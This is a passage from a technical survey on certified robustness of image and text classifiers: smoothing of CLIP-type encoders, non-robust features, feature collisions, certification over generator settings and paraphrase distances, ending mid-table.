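Suppose a_y = 0.9, a_k = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. Then γ is 0.8, and the image from the earlier example keeps its label within a radius of about 0.18. The requirement is far stricter when the similarities are close. If two captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 to an image and 0.8 to each other, γ is about 0.9995, and a radius exists only if Ŝ exceeds 0.9997.

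### Radii for CLIP-type encoders

Pretrained encoders get low scores on their own because noise changes their features too much. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add a small network on each side. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the image before encoding, and a "mapper" refines the resulting features. Both are trained to bring the features of noisy images close to those of clean ones. The mapper must also preserve the mean and spread of each feature so that existing heads can still use them. Xia and colleagues trained the networks on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet categories and tested on 2,500 other images from the same categories.

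The table gives results for three encoders at σ = 0.5. The feature radius is the distance within which the similarity stays above 0.5. Both accuracy columns show results with the added modules.

| Encoder | Mean feature radius, encoder alone | Mean feature radius, with modules | Certified accuracy at 0.5, Feature-Space Smoothing | Certified accuracy at 0.5, ordinary smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
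| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 71.3% | 71.0% |

For classification, the new bound does about as well as ordinary smoothing. Its advantage is that one smoothed encoder can serve several heads.

The accuracy figures, however, probably measure the output of the trained head rather than CLIP's own features. The head gathers each class around its reference vector, and its output changes less under noise. That would explain why, at distance 0.5, 72.6% of images had a certified label but only 37.2% had a certified feature similarity above 0.5. Xia and colleagues instead attribute the gap to features moving a long way without crossing a decision boundary. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and features that far from every boundary must be more than 120 degrees from features of any other class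 that are equally far from the boundaries. Three vectors can't all be more than 120 degrees apart, so this explanation could apply to at most two of the 50 classes.

Of all the experiments by Xia and colleagues, a caption-matching test comes closest to the semantic question, and it has the weakest certificates. The test used the encoder's features directly. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of images from the COCO collection, but the researchers could certify only 10.8% at distance 0.25, with σ = 0.25. For SigLIP 2 the figures were 67.7% and 20.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to captions that overlap in meaning and therefore have nearly equal similarities to the image.

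They also tested the smoothed encoders inside multimodal models, which give text answers to questions about images. An attacker could change every pixel value by up to 16 of 255 levels to make the model respond as if it had been given a different image. The strongest attack cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at classifying images from 92.4% to 3.8%, and smoothing raised it to 87.2%. Smoothing also reduced how often the model gave the attacker's intended answer, from 81.0% of cases to 0.2%. For captions, it raised accuracy under this attack from 1% to 65%. Using eight noisy copies instead of one increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

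No certificate covers these results. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 16 levels moves the image a distance of 24, about 50 times the certified radii. Eight copies also give only a rough average.

One comparison in these tests is evidence against treating feature similarity as a measure of meaning. Under the strongest attack, TeCoA, an encoder trained on attacked images, kept an average similarity of 0.674 to its own clean features, but LLaVA captioned only 21% of the images correctly with it. The smoothed original encoder had a lower similarity, 0.587, but LLaVA captioned 65% correctly with it. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on attacked images had shifted TeCoA's features, making them less compatible with the language model.

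### Useful features that people cannot see

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input in the most damaging way allowed. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favors neither robustly useful nor non-robust features.

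To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues assigned a random label to each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered each image slightly until a standard classifier predicted that label, then stored the altered image under it. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a second version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify the test images. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

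An example with two features shows how a tiny change can carry so much information. Suppose the first feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature separates the classes better because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. If the features vary independently, the most accurate linear classifier weights them 1 and 40, and a typical member of the first class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second feature by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier predicts the other class.

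Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two distances. The natural distance for the data is measured in standard deviations, while the attacker's limit is Euclidean. Training against the attacker produces a classifier whose distance blends the two. Robust training therefore moves a model towards whatever distance its designers chose, and Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of meaning.

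Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A certificate that favours stable features could therefore discard semantic information along with the noise.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments with similar results, but found that some attacks use no feature of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an attack also changes the copies' outputs, it has altered something all the networks learned from the data. If their outputs barely change, it has exploited a quirk of one network. When each pixel could change by up to one level out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard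 CIFAR-10 network relied almost entirely on such quirks. At eight levels, only 0.2% did. A certificate with a very small radius may therefore mostly rule out attacks that exploit quirks, which have little to do with the features a network uses.

Crawford and colleagues also re-examined a "robust" training set like the one Ilyas and colleagues had built from the features of an attack-trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave a network with 42.2% accuracy under attacks of three levels but only 2.0% at eight levels, where the attack-trained network had 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had taken this gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had reverted to non-robust features even though its training images came from a robust network, so cleaning the data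 apparently doesn't determine which features a network learns from it.

The same trade-off appears in medicine. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (April 2026) ran the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained against attacks were less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images (76.1% against 88.6% on the tissue slides), but much more accurate on most collections when blur, noise or changed contrast degraded the images. On degraded retinal scans, they reached 60.9%, against 27.7% for ordinary networks.

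This is good evidence that stability against tiny attacks can carry over to larger, noticeable changes, but weaker evidence about what the features mean. Mouton and colleagues illustrate the link to anatomy with maps of the pixels that influenced the answer for a single kidney scan, and they didn't ask radiologists to judge the features.

### Robust encoders and human perception

The early case for robust encoders was based on what their features look like. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its features nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used a standard encoder, but it resembled the second when they used an encoder trained against attacks. The robust encoder produced this resemblance even for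 kinds of objects missing from the training data. When they increased a single coordinate of the robust features as far as possible, recognisable patterns appeared in the image, and the same coordinate produced the same pattern from different starting images.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that similar robust features seem to entail similar meaning. If that held generally, a cosine bound on a robust encoder would come close to a semantic guarantee. But their evidence is largely visual, and later studies that measured agreement with people or animals give their conclusion less support.

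Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in each system's features that best separates the two and measured each image's position along it. They correlated these positions between systems. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and a standard network. Training networks against attacks greatly increased their correlation with one another but did not increase their correlation with the monkeys.

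In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues compared robust classifiers with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for images that two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 images. Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual participants on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images generated to test it. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

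The design forces the average agreement across all four classifiers to be 50%, because a participant's choice always matches exactly one of the two classifiers that disagree. The informative finding is that no classifier was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore partly match human categorisation, but on images chosen to be difficult they agree with people much less often than people agree with one another.

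### Feature collisions

An encoder can also fail in a way that no head can correct. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, consider two inputs u and v from different classes, each of which an attacker may change by up to ε. They call it a collision when an allowed change to u and an allowed change to v produce exactly the same features. The head must then give the same answer for both changed inputs, so it gets at least one of them wrong. If the head outputs probabilities, the worst-case probabilities of the correct label for u and v add up to at most 1.

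Their smallest example is an encoder that replaces negative coordinates with zero, as a ReLU layer does. Let u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Moving u by 5 can give (4, 0), and moving v by 5 can give (4, −5), which the encoder maps to (4, 0) as well. Without the encoder, the two points would have to meet halfway, moving 6.02 each. Discarding negative values therefore reduces the largest change that any classifier distinguishing u from v could withstand, from 6.02 to 5.

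Bhagoji and colleagues bound the loss of every possible head by searching for collisions between all pairs of training images from two classes and recording them as a graph. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the first linear layer and the ReLU after it caused much of the drop in robustness. Networks trained against attacks had fewer collisions, and narrower networks had more. The search can't handle attention layers, so it can't be used on the transformer encoders that Xia and colleagues smoothed.

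A cosine bound can exclude collisions, but only for images whose clean features are far enough apart. If each image's attacked features keep a similarity of at least c to its clean features, the two images cannot collide when their clean features have a similarity below 2c² − 1. For c = 0.75, that threshold is 0.125. Two images with a clean similarity of 0.6 need a c of about 0.894. An encoder with Ŝ = 0.95 and σ = 0.5 guarantees this only up to a distance of about 0.01.

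The collision theorem applies as stated to semantic changes, because it allows any set of permitted changes to an input. For example, the set could contain every photograph of the same bird taken within five degrees of the original angle. The features can also be semantic. Bird species with identical concept answers collide even when the image is unchanged.

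## Images produced from known settings: colour formulas, renderers and generative models

A generator is a function G that turns a list of settings s into an image G(s). Each setting has a meaning known in advance, such as a hue shift, a camera angle or the strength of a smile. G and a classifier f form a single function, h(s) = f(G(s)), just as a renderer and the model that receives its images do, and the standard tools can certify h.

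### Certifying settings instead of pixels

A pixel certificate already implies a certified radius in s. Suppose f's answer is certified not to change within a pixel distance of 0.5, and G has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so changing s by 1 moves the image by at most 10. Then changing s by up to 0.5/10 = 0.05 moves the image by at most 0.5, and f's answer stays the same.

This radius is valid but often far too small. Suppose the 0.5 came from a margin of 0.5 that can change by at most 1 per unit of pixel distance. The margin might change much more slowly along the images that G produces, say by at most 0.2 per unit of s. Working with h directly then gives a radius of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is 50 times as large.

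The direct method does better because it accounts for how pixels change together. Suppose a score equals one pixel's value minus another's and is currently 0.2. Brightening the image by b raises both values equally, so the score doesn't change as long as neither pixel reaches its maximum. A pixel certificate assumes only that each value moves by at most b, so it has to cover the case where the first value falls by b and the second rises by b. It fails at b = 0.1, where those changes would bring the score to zero.

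In exchange, the guarantee covers only images that G can produce from settings in the certified range. An attacker who changes individual pixels can easily produce an image outside this set, however large the radius in s.

### Hue and rotation as extra layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) applies the direct method to changes that have an exact formula. Its system, Semantify-NN, writes the formula as extra network layers placed in front of the classifier. The photograph is fixed, so the enlarged network's only input is the amount of change. Verifiers built for pixel changes can then check this network as they would any other.

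Hue suits this method well. As a pure colour moves around the colour wheel from red, its red value stays at the maximum for 60 degrees, falls linearly to zero over the next 60, stays at zero for 120 degrees and then climbs back. Because this function is piecewise linear, a few ReLU units can reproduce it exactly. Saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast need similar layers.

The table gives average certified hue shifts, converted to degrees. The first two columns of results come from translating the hue shift into pixel limits, with either one limit for the whole image or one for each pixel. The last column gives the smallest shift at which a search found an error, so the true limit lies between the values in the last two columns.

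| Network | One pixel limit | Limit per pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers, range split | Smallest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.2° | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.4° | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| German traffic signs | 0.9° | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |

These networks are small, and the CIFAR-10 ones classify only 60–70% of images correctly. Mohapatra and colleagues also tested each of 200 images against one randomly chosen wrong label, so the radius against all wrong labels may be smaller. The advantage over pixel limits is still large. However, keeping the same answer may not always be right, because a shift of 139 degrees turns a red traffic sign green.

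Rotation is harder to verify. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. An original pixel affects a given position in the rotated image only within a narrow range of angles, where its influence can be strong. The verifiers use straight-line bounds, which fit such a spike badly.

A theorem in the paper shows that every verifier of this type has this problem. If one pass of the verifier proves a set of images safe, it also proves every pixel-by-pixel blend of them safe. Blending a vertical stroke with the same stroke turned by 90 degrees gives a plus sign, which may belong to another class. One pass therefore cannot certify a wide range of angles, even for a classifier that handles every rotation correctly.

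The remedy is to divide the range into parts and certify each one separately, but doing this naively would have taken about 40,000 parts. Mohapatra and colleagues instead compute the possible values of each neuron for every small part, merge them, and build one set of straight-line bounds from the result. With 100 such parts inside every half-degree interval, the certified rotation of handwritten digits rose from 0.6 to 46 degrees for one network, close to the 51 degrees at which the search found errors. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 0.006 to 15 degrees, but the search found no errors before 38 degrees, which left a large gap between the certified rotation and the first known error.

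There are only finitely many ways to shift an image by whole pixels or place a square patch on it, so the researchers needed no such methods for these changes. They checked every altered image, which took less than 1.4 seconds. Angles and hues can't be checked this way because they take infinitely many values. Testing 30° and 30.00009°, for example, does not exclude a failure in between.

### Choosing the size of each step

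When a range is divided into parts, the verifier fails if the parts are too large and time is wasted if they are too small. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, a system that uses the results of earlier steps to choose the size of the next part. VeeP starts at the original image and repeatedly runs an existing verifier to try to prove robustness over the next part of the range.

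VeeP uses the steps so far to predict whether the verifier will succeed on a stretch of length δ and at what speed, measured as length proved per second. On large networks, the time for one step grows roughly like e^(βδ) for some β, so the speed is proportional to δe^(−βδ). The speed is greatest at δ = 1/β, and a step three times as long proves about 60% less per second. VeeP picks the fastest step that it expects to succeed. A poor prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate, because the verifier still has to prove every stretch.

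Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested their verifier, VeeP, on changes in hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast, using networks that included ResNets for CIFAR-10 and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP certified on average 96% of the largest range that could be certified, in 29 minutes. Splitting the range into equal parts certified 73% in 62 minutes, and repeated halving after each failure certified 74% in 54 minutes. VeeP took 1.2 times as long as an ideal procedure that is given the best next step in advance.

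These methods work because there are few settings. Cutting each setting into 100 parts requires 100 proofs for one setting and 10 billion for five.

### Renderers for pose and lighting

Moving a camera reveals surfaces that rotating the original photograph cannot show. A renderer can produce the new view because it has a three-dimensional model of the scene. Jain and colleagues, and Hamdi and Ghanem, each gave a renderer's images to a classifier, but they searched for failures instead of proving that there were none.

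Some failures can be found with almost no search. Jain and colleagues rotated their rendered objects at random by up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 4.0% on buses but only from 99.9% to 96.9% on aeroplanes, a difference that an average over classes would hide.

Hamdi and Ghanem came closer to a certificate. They looked for ranges of camera angle and elevation where a classifier performs well, which they defined as a high average score for the correct class with low variance. These conditions still permit failures. If the score is 1 in 99% of the range and 0 in the remaining 1%, the average is 0.99 and the variance about 0.01. Their maps of the Inception v3 network show such "traps", where the score collapses in the middle of a range of confident answers. Their search also estimates the average from the corners of the range, so it can miss a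 narrow trap.

A bound on how fast a classifier's margin changes with viewing angle would make it possible to prove, from a grid of rendered views, that the classifier makes no errors between them. Suppose the margin can change by at most 0.2 per degree and the views are one degree apart. Every angle in between is then within half a degree of a tested view, so a margin above 0.1 at every tested view rules out errors. Such a bound is easier to obtain for lighting than for pose because, with the scene and camera fixed, the light reaching each pixel is a weighted sum of the lamps' intensities, which a single linear layer can compute. A change of pose can bring hidden surfaces into view, and the pixels at their edges may change very quickly.

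Randomized smoothing doesn't need a slope. Suppose we vary the camera angle with Gaussian noise of 5 degrees and the classifier predicts the same class for 99% of views. The radius is then 5 × 2.33, or about 11.6 degrees. But the smoothed classifier needs those noisy views for every prediction. Rendering them is practical in a simulator, but a car on the road has only the views its cameras recorded and would have to reconstruct the scene first.

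### Certificates along a line in latent space

There is no simple formula for opening a person's eyes or adding fog to an image, so researchers use trained generative models instead. A straight line through such a model's latent space produces a continuous series of images. GenProve, an early system of this kind by Mirman and colleagues, certified the images between an original and an altered version. Yuan, Wang and Su object in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) that the altered version may not exist and that the images in between can change other properties, such as a person's gender when only the head should turn.

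Their own system, GCert, starts from one image and moves in a direction meant to change a single property. It finds such directions by calculating how small movements in latent space change the image and extracting perpendicular directions that have a clear effect. It also retrains the generator so that images change gradually along a line.

The proof can be exact if G and f use only linear layers and ReLU units. They then map the line to a chain of straight pieces that bends only where a unit switches on or off. Along each piece, the difference between two scores changes linearly, so its lowest value is at one of the ends. Checking the ends of all the pieces therefore covers every point on the line, without the looseness of straight-line bounds. For a network with a fixed number of layers, the computing time grows polynomially with width, while the time for exact certification of a full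 region grows exponentially.

On handwritten digits, GCert certified a three-layer fully connected network against rotations of 41 degrees on average, and a six-layer convolutional network against rotations of 72 degrees on average. Training the convolutional network on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits raised its average to 90 degrees. Each certificate took less than four seconds to compute.

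For larger images, Yuan and colleagues used approximate verifiers. They added artificial weather to 500 driving scenes of 256 by 128 pixels and certified that the steering decision stayed the same in 97.5% of scenes in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain. The figures for fog were 96.2% and 61.7%. The remaining scenes may include real failures as well as cases where the bounds were too loose.

The GCert paper also reports how much of a line is safe when part of it is not. A face recognition network compared two photographs, one of which GCert altered. The network's answer stayed the same along at least 97.6% of the line when GCert turned the head, but along only 60.3% to 69.7% when it closed the eyes or added glasses. These percentages describe typical behaviour along the line, but they do not certify all of it, because an attacker can pick the unsafe part.

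Yuan and colleagues don't establish their claim that the line contains every image with the intended change and no others, which would make the certificate exact for real rotations as well. They derive it from the requirement that different latent points give different images and nearby points give similar ones. A generator can meet both conditions and still never produce a particular rotated photograph. It could also distort the digit slightly while rotating it.

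The same gap affects the comparison of GCert with DeepG, which bounds the pixel values of images rotated by formula. GCert's pixel ranges were about 40% narrower for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Some of that may be a real gain in precision, but ranges computed from G's images can also be narrower because they leave out images that the formula produces, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A better sign is that the measured rotation, position, size and shear stayed within the expected range in all 10,000 checks on generated digits.

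### An ellipsoid of facial changes

A line covers one change at a time, but a person can smile and turn their head at the same time. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) certifies robustness to combined changes in five attributes: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Each attribute corresponds to a direction in the latent space of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces.

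The directions have no common unit, so the researchers gave each one a budget. They looked at many generated faces and judged how far they could move in each direction before the face might seem to belong to someone else. The budgets were 0.8 for smile, 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for the other three. To measure the overall size of a change, they divided the movement in each direction by its budget and combined the results as in Euclidean distance. Changes of size at most 1 are allowed, and they form an ellipsoid that is longest in the smile direction and shortest in the gender direction. Using half of every budget at once gives a size of √(5 × 0.25), or about 1.12, which is just outside the ellipsoid.

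The certificate uses randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise along the five directions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, p_A the probability of the most likely identity and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer stays the same for every change δ with

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the noise's standard deviation for each attribute equals that attribute's budget, the left-hand side is the overall size just described. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28. The certificate then covers the whole ellipsoid of allowed changes and extends to 1.03 for smile and 0.26 for gender.

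Pérez and colleagues applied this to three widely used face recognition models. They estimated the probability for each of 500 generated identities by drawing 10,000 noisy faces. Certified accuracy within the allowed region was "remarkably low", although the models still recognised 84.9%, 76.9% and 71.0% of faces under a standard attack limited to the same region. The researchers conclude that stronger attacks could fool the models.

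This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because failing to certify a face does not show that an attack exists. The noise could also explain the failure. With five attributes and noise as wide as the budgets, only about 4% of noisy faces stay inside the allowed region, and the typical change is about 2.2 times the allowed size. Many noisy faces may no longer look like the same person. Narrower noise reduces this problem but makes the test stricter. With noise half as wide, covering the whole region can require the correct identity in 97.7% of samples, up from 84.1%.

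The attacks are no more reliable as a measure of robustness. One attack fooled the best model on about 15% of faces within the budget. Another, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, succeeded within the budget on only 3 of 5,000 faces. Robustness also depended on how many people the model had to tell apart. Accuracy under the first attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 identities to around 70% with a million.

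### A latent space shared with the classifier

All these methods propagate bounds through the image, and the bounds widen as a few latent values become thousands of pixels. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment Under Semantic Specifications*, avoid this step. In their system, AuditAI, an encoder turns the image into latent values z. A generator can rebuild the image from z to show people what a latent value means, but the proof doesn't use it. The classifier's remaining layers read z directly, so the verifier only has to analyse those layers.

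Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a separate chest X-ray classifier for each amount of latent change ε. For pneumonia detection, 2% of test images lacked a certificate at ε = 0.5, 12% at ε = 1 and 43% at ε = 2. On ImageNet, AuditAI's advantage over a network trained against pixel changes depended heavily on the unit of measurement. When half the test images lacked a certificate, AuditAI tolerated a latent change of 12% of the usual value, while the pixel-trained network tolerated 0.14%. When the change was measured as distance between images, AuditAI's advantage was only 17%.

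The certificate applies to real changes only if the encoder turns them into the expected latent change. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this by directly brightening photographs of towers. Of 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified for ε = 0.5, they counted 96 as open to attack in pixel space, and they cite this result in describing the certification as robust. That 9.6% is high for a guarantee that is supposed to have no exceptions, but it may be an overestimate because the verifier they used can fail to prove a safe image safe.

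AuditAI also gives users one approved range for each latent value, calculated from averages over the training images. A new image with a value inside that range still needs its own proof to be certified, because its other latent values may differ from those of every training image.

### From generated images to real ones

The margin determines how closely G must match real photographs. Suppose every real variation lies within a pixel distance d of some image in the certified range. If the margin is at least m throughout the range and changes by at most L per unit of pixel distance, the answer is also correct for those real variations whenever m > Ld. With m = 0.5 and L = 1, this requires d < 0.5, which is a very small distance for a photograph. The distance d is close to zero for exact colour formulas, but it has to be measured for trained generators.

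Training data with examples of the change make it possible to estimate d. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention a method by Wong and Kolter (2020) that learns a set of perturbations from explicit examples, using a generator that also takes the original image as input. One can hold out some pairs of original and changed images and measure how closely the generator reproduces the changed ones. This gives an estimate of d for similar pairs, but not a limit for every possible pair. AuditAI and the face certificate use generators trained without such pairs, so they can work with many more datasets but can't be checked this way.

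Realistic output is weaker evidence, because a generator can make convincing images and still omit whole kinds of variation. In AuditAI's human study, people could not tell generated X-rays from real ones for ε up to 1, but identified them more than 70% of the time at ε = 4. This helps set an upper limit on ε, but doesn't show that the certified range includes the X-rays a hospital will encounter. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues state that GCert cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data.

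Each direction should also change only one property. Suppose moving by 1 in the "smile" direction adds one unit of smile and 0.3 units of age. A certificate along that line covers smile and age increasing together, but not a change in smile alone. An ellipsoid can cover that change if a second direction changes only age and the effects add up. A pure smile is then one step in the smile direction and 0.3 steps back in the age direction, a combined length of 1.04, so with equal budgets the ellipsoid needs only 4% more radius. Pérez and colleagues report that their directions are still partly mixed, and data alone do not determine which latent direction should be called "smile".

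The correct label may also change as ε increases. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave generated X-rays to a separate pneumonia classifier trained on real patients. Its accuracy fell from 85% at ε = 0.5 to 75% at ε = 2. Either this classifier is less accurate on unusual images, or some of the images no longer show the intended condition. In the second case, a certificate at ε = 2 would guarantee the wrong answer for those images.

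### Testing named changes with a diffusion model

SEFAR, the testing method by Mozumder and colleagues, can cover changes that have no formula or latent direction. Its users arrange named features in trees. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into black, green and blue. A diffusion model edits photographs from written instructions, starting with the broadest features. When the model under test fails, a vision-language model compares the edited image with the original and names the differences. The next round concentrates on those differences. The comparison can also reveal features the user never listed, as it did with the colour teal.

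The researchers started with 100 images for each requirement and made ten edits per image and feature. On average, 16.3% of tests exposed a failure. For the rule against accelerating towards a vehicle close ahead, making that vehicle green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, and turning it into a truck caused failures in 10.5%. Making it a green truck caused failures in 25.5%, fewer than the colour change alone. For the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane, combining two changes caused more failures than either alone. The car broke this rule in 29.1% of tests with altered lighting, 26.7% with an altered traffic-light pole and 51.3% with both.

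Some of these failures may be false alarms, because an edit can remove the situation the rule covers. Automatic checks found that 93.4% of edited images still showed it. The remaining 6.6% is large enough to matter against an average failure rate of 16.3%. In the worst result, changing the background made the car in the leftmost lane fail 90.3% of tests. False alarms cannot explain that result, because about 90% of those images passed the check.

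A model that passes ten random edits of one photograph could still fail on as many as 26% of such edits, at the usual 95% confidence level. Smoothing could turn repeated edits into a guarantee, but Pérez and colleagues needed 10,000 images for each face. At one second per edit, making that many from a single photograph would take almost three hours. Smoothing would also need a numerical scale for each feature so that it could add Gaussian noise, and "a different background" has no such scale.

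## Paraphrased sentences: the model's distances against a reference's distances

A sentence has no setting that can be varied in small steps, as a camera angle can. Checking every allowed edit works only for very short texts, because ten words with five synonyms each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of one sentence. Most researchers therefore turn sentences into embeddings and measure distances between the embeddings. This makes small steps possible, but two sentences with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning.

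A guarantee for paraphrases therefore involves two distances. The first is how far the classifier's features move, and the second is meant to measure how much the meaning has changed. The guarantee requires that whenever the second is small, the first is too small to change the classifier's answer.

### Comparing a classifier with an oracle

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) compare a classifier with an "oracle", their term for the process that produces the correct labels. For images and text, the oracle is usually a person. They assume the oracle, like the classifier, can be split into an encoder and a head, so each has a feature space with its own distance. They call a classifier "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that are close in the oracle's space and have the same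 correct label.

By their theorem, a classifier is strong-robust if the two feature spaces are topologically equivalent. This means that a map continuous in both directions pairs the points of the two spaces one to one, so inputs that approach each other in one space also do so in the other. Robustness requires only that inputs close together in the oracle's space also be close in the classifier's. A classifier that doesn't separate inputs people see as different may be inaccurate, but it is still robust to small changes.

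The theorem also requires the classifier to be continuous "almost everywhere", meaning that every input, except for a set with probability zero, has some neighbourhood in the classifier's feature space where the label stays the same. Ordinary networks meet this condition because an input almost never lies exactly on the decision boundary. But the proof uses one neighbourhood size for all inputs, and a band of fixed width around the boundary has nonzero probability. For example, if a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the boundary is at 0.5, about 0.5% of pairs within 0.01 of each other lie on opposite sides. A more general version of the theorem deals with this by requiring such pairs to be rare.

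Topological equivalence also doesn't limit how much larger one distance can be than the other. If the classifier's distances are 1,000 times the oracle's, the spaces are still equivalent, but a change of 0.001 in the oracle's space moves the classifier's features by 1. The theorem can show that a typical input has some safe radius, but not how large it is.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a single unnecessary feature, one the classifier extracts and the oracle doesn't, is enough to destroy strong-robustness. One of their examples is a spam email with extra words in a font too small for people to see. This conclusion goes too far, because the classifier's head may give the unnecessary feature no weight. They assume in their proof that inputs far apart in the classifier's features must get different labels, which does not follow from their premises. Their warning is still valid for unnecessary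 features that can change the classifier's answer.

Applying the theorem requires the oracle's feature space, and nobody can write down the space in which people compare sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for human oracles in general. They give one example of an oracle that a computer can run, a "sandbox" that opens a suspicious PDF file in a virtual machine and records what the file does. The sandbox can show whether an altered file is still malicious, but it provides labels rather than distances and is too slow to replace a classifier. To compare the meanings of sentences, researchers have to use a substitute, usually a second embedding model.

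### The worst ratio between two embeddings

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari take this approach, and their theory supplies the amounts that topology leaves out. A reference model measures the change in meaning, while the target model gives the answer. They describe small changes to a sentence by a list of numbers u, with u = 0 for the original. The target's Jacobian J_M is the matrix of rates at which its features change with each entry of u, and J_P is the same matrix for the reference. For small u, the target's features move by J_M u and the reference's by J_P u. The attacker's problem is to

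maximise ‖J_M u‖ while keeping ‖J_P u‖ ≤ η,

where η is the largest change in meaning that the attacker may make, as measured by the reference.

Squaring both lengths gives uᵀAu and uᵀBu, with A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P. At the best u, the attacker has used the whole budget and can't gain by sliding along the edge of the allowed region. The slopes of the two expressions must then point the same way, which gives

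Au = λBu.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = λη², so the target's features can move by at most η√λ*, where λ* is the largest solution. The largest solution does not depend on the coordinates chosen for u, which matters because paraphrases have no natural coordinates.

Suppose J_M = diag(3, 1) and J_P = diag(0.5, 1). A unit step in the first direction then moves the target by 3 and the reference by 0.5, and a unit step in the second moves both by 1. Here A = diag(9, 1), B = diag(0.25, 1), and the solutions are 36 and 1, so the worst ratio is √36 = 6. If the answer is safe as long as the target's features move by less than 0.2, the semantic radius is 0.2/6, or about 0.033.

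The head may not be sensitive to the worst direction. For two labels and a linear head with weights w of length 1, let γ be the distance from the sentence's features to the decision boundary. In the linear approximation, a change within the budget can flip the answer exactly when

η√Σ_w > γ, with Σ_w = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀw.

Here √Σ_w is the largest movement along w per unit of reference movement, and it never exceeds √λ*. The table gives the semantic radius γ/√Σ_w for three heads in the example, each with γ = 0.2.

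| Head's weights | Worst ratio for this head | Semantic radius |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 0.033 |
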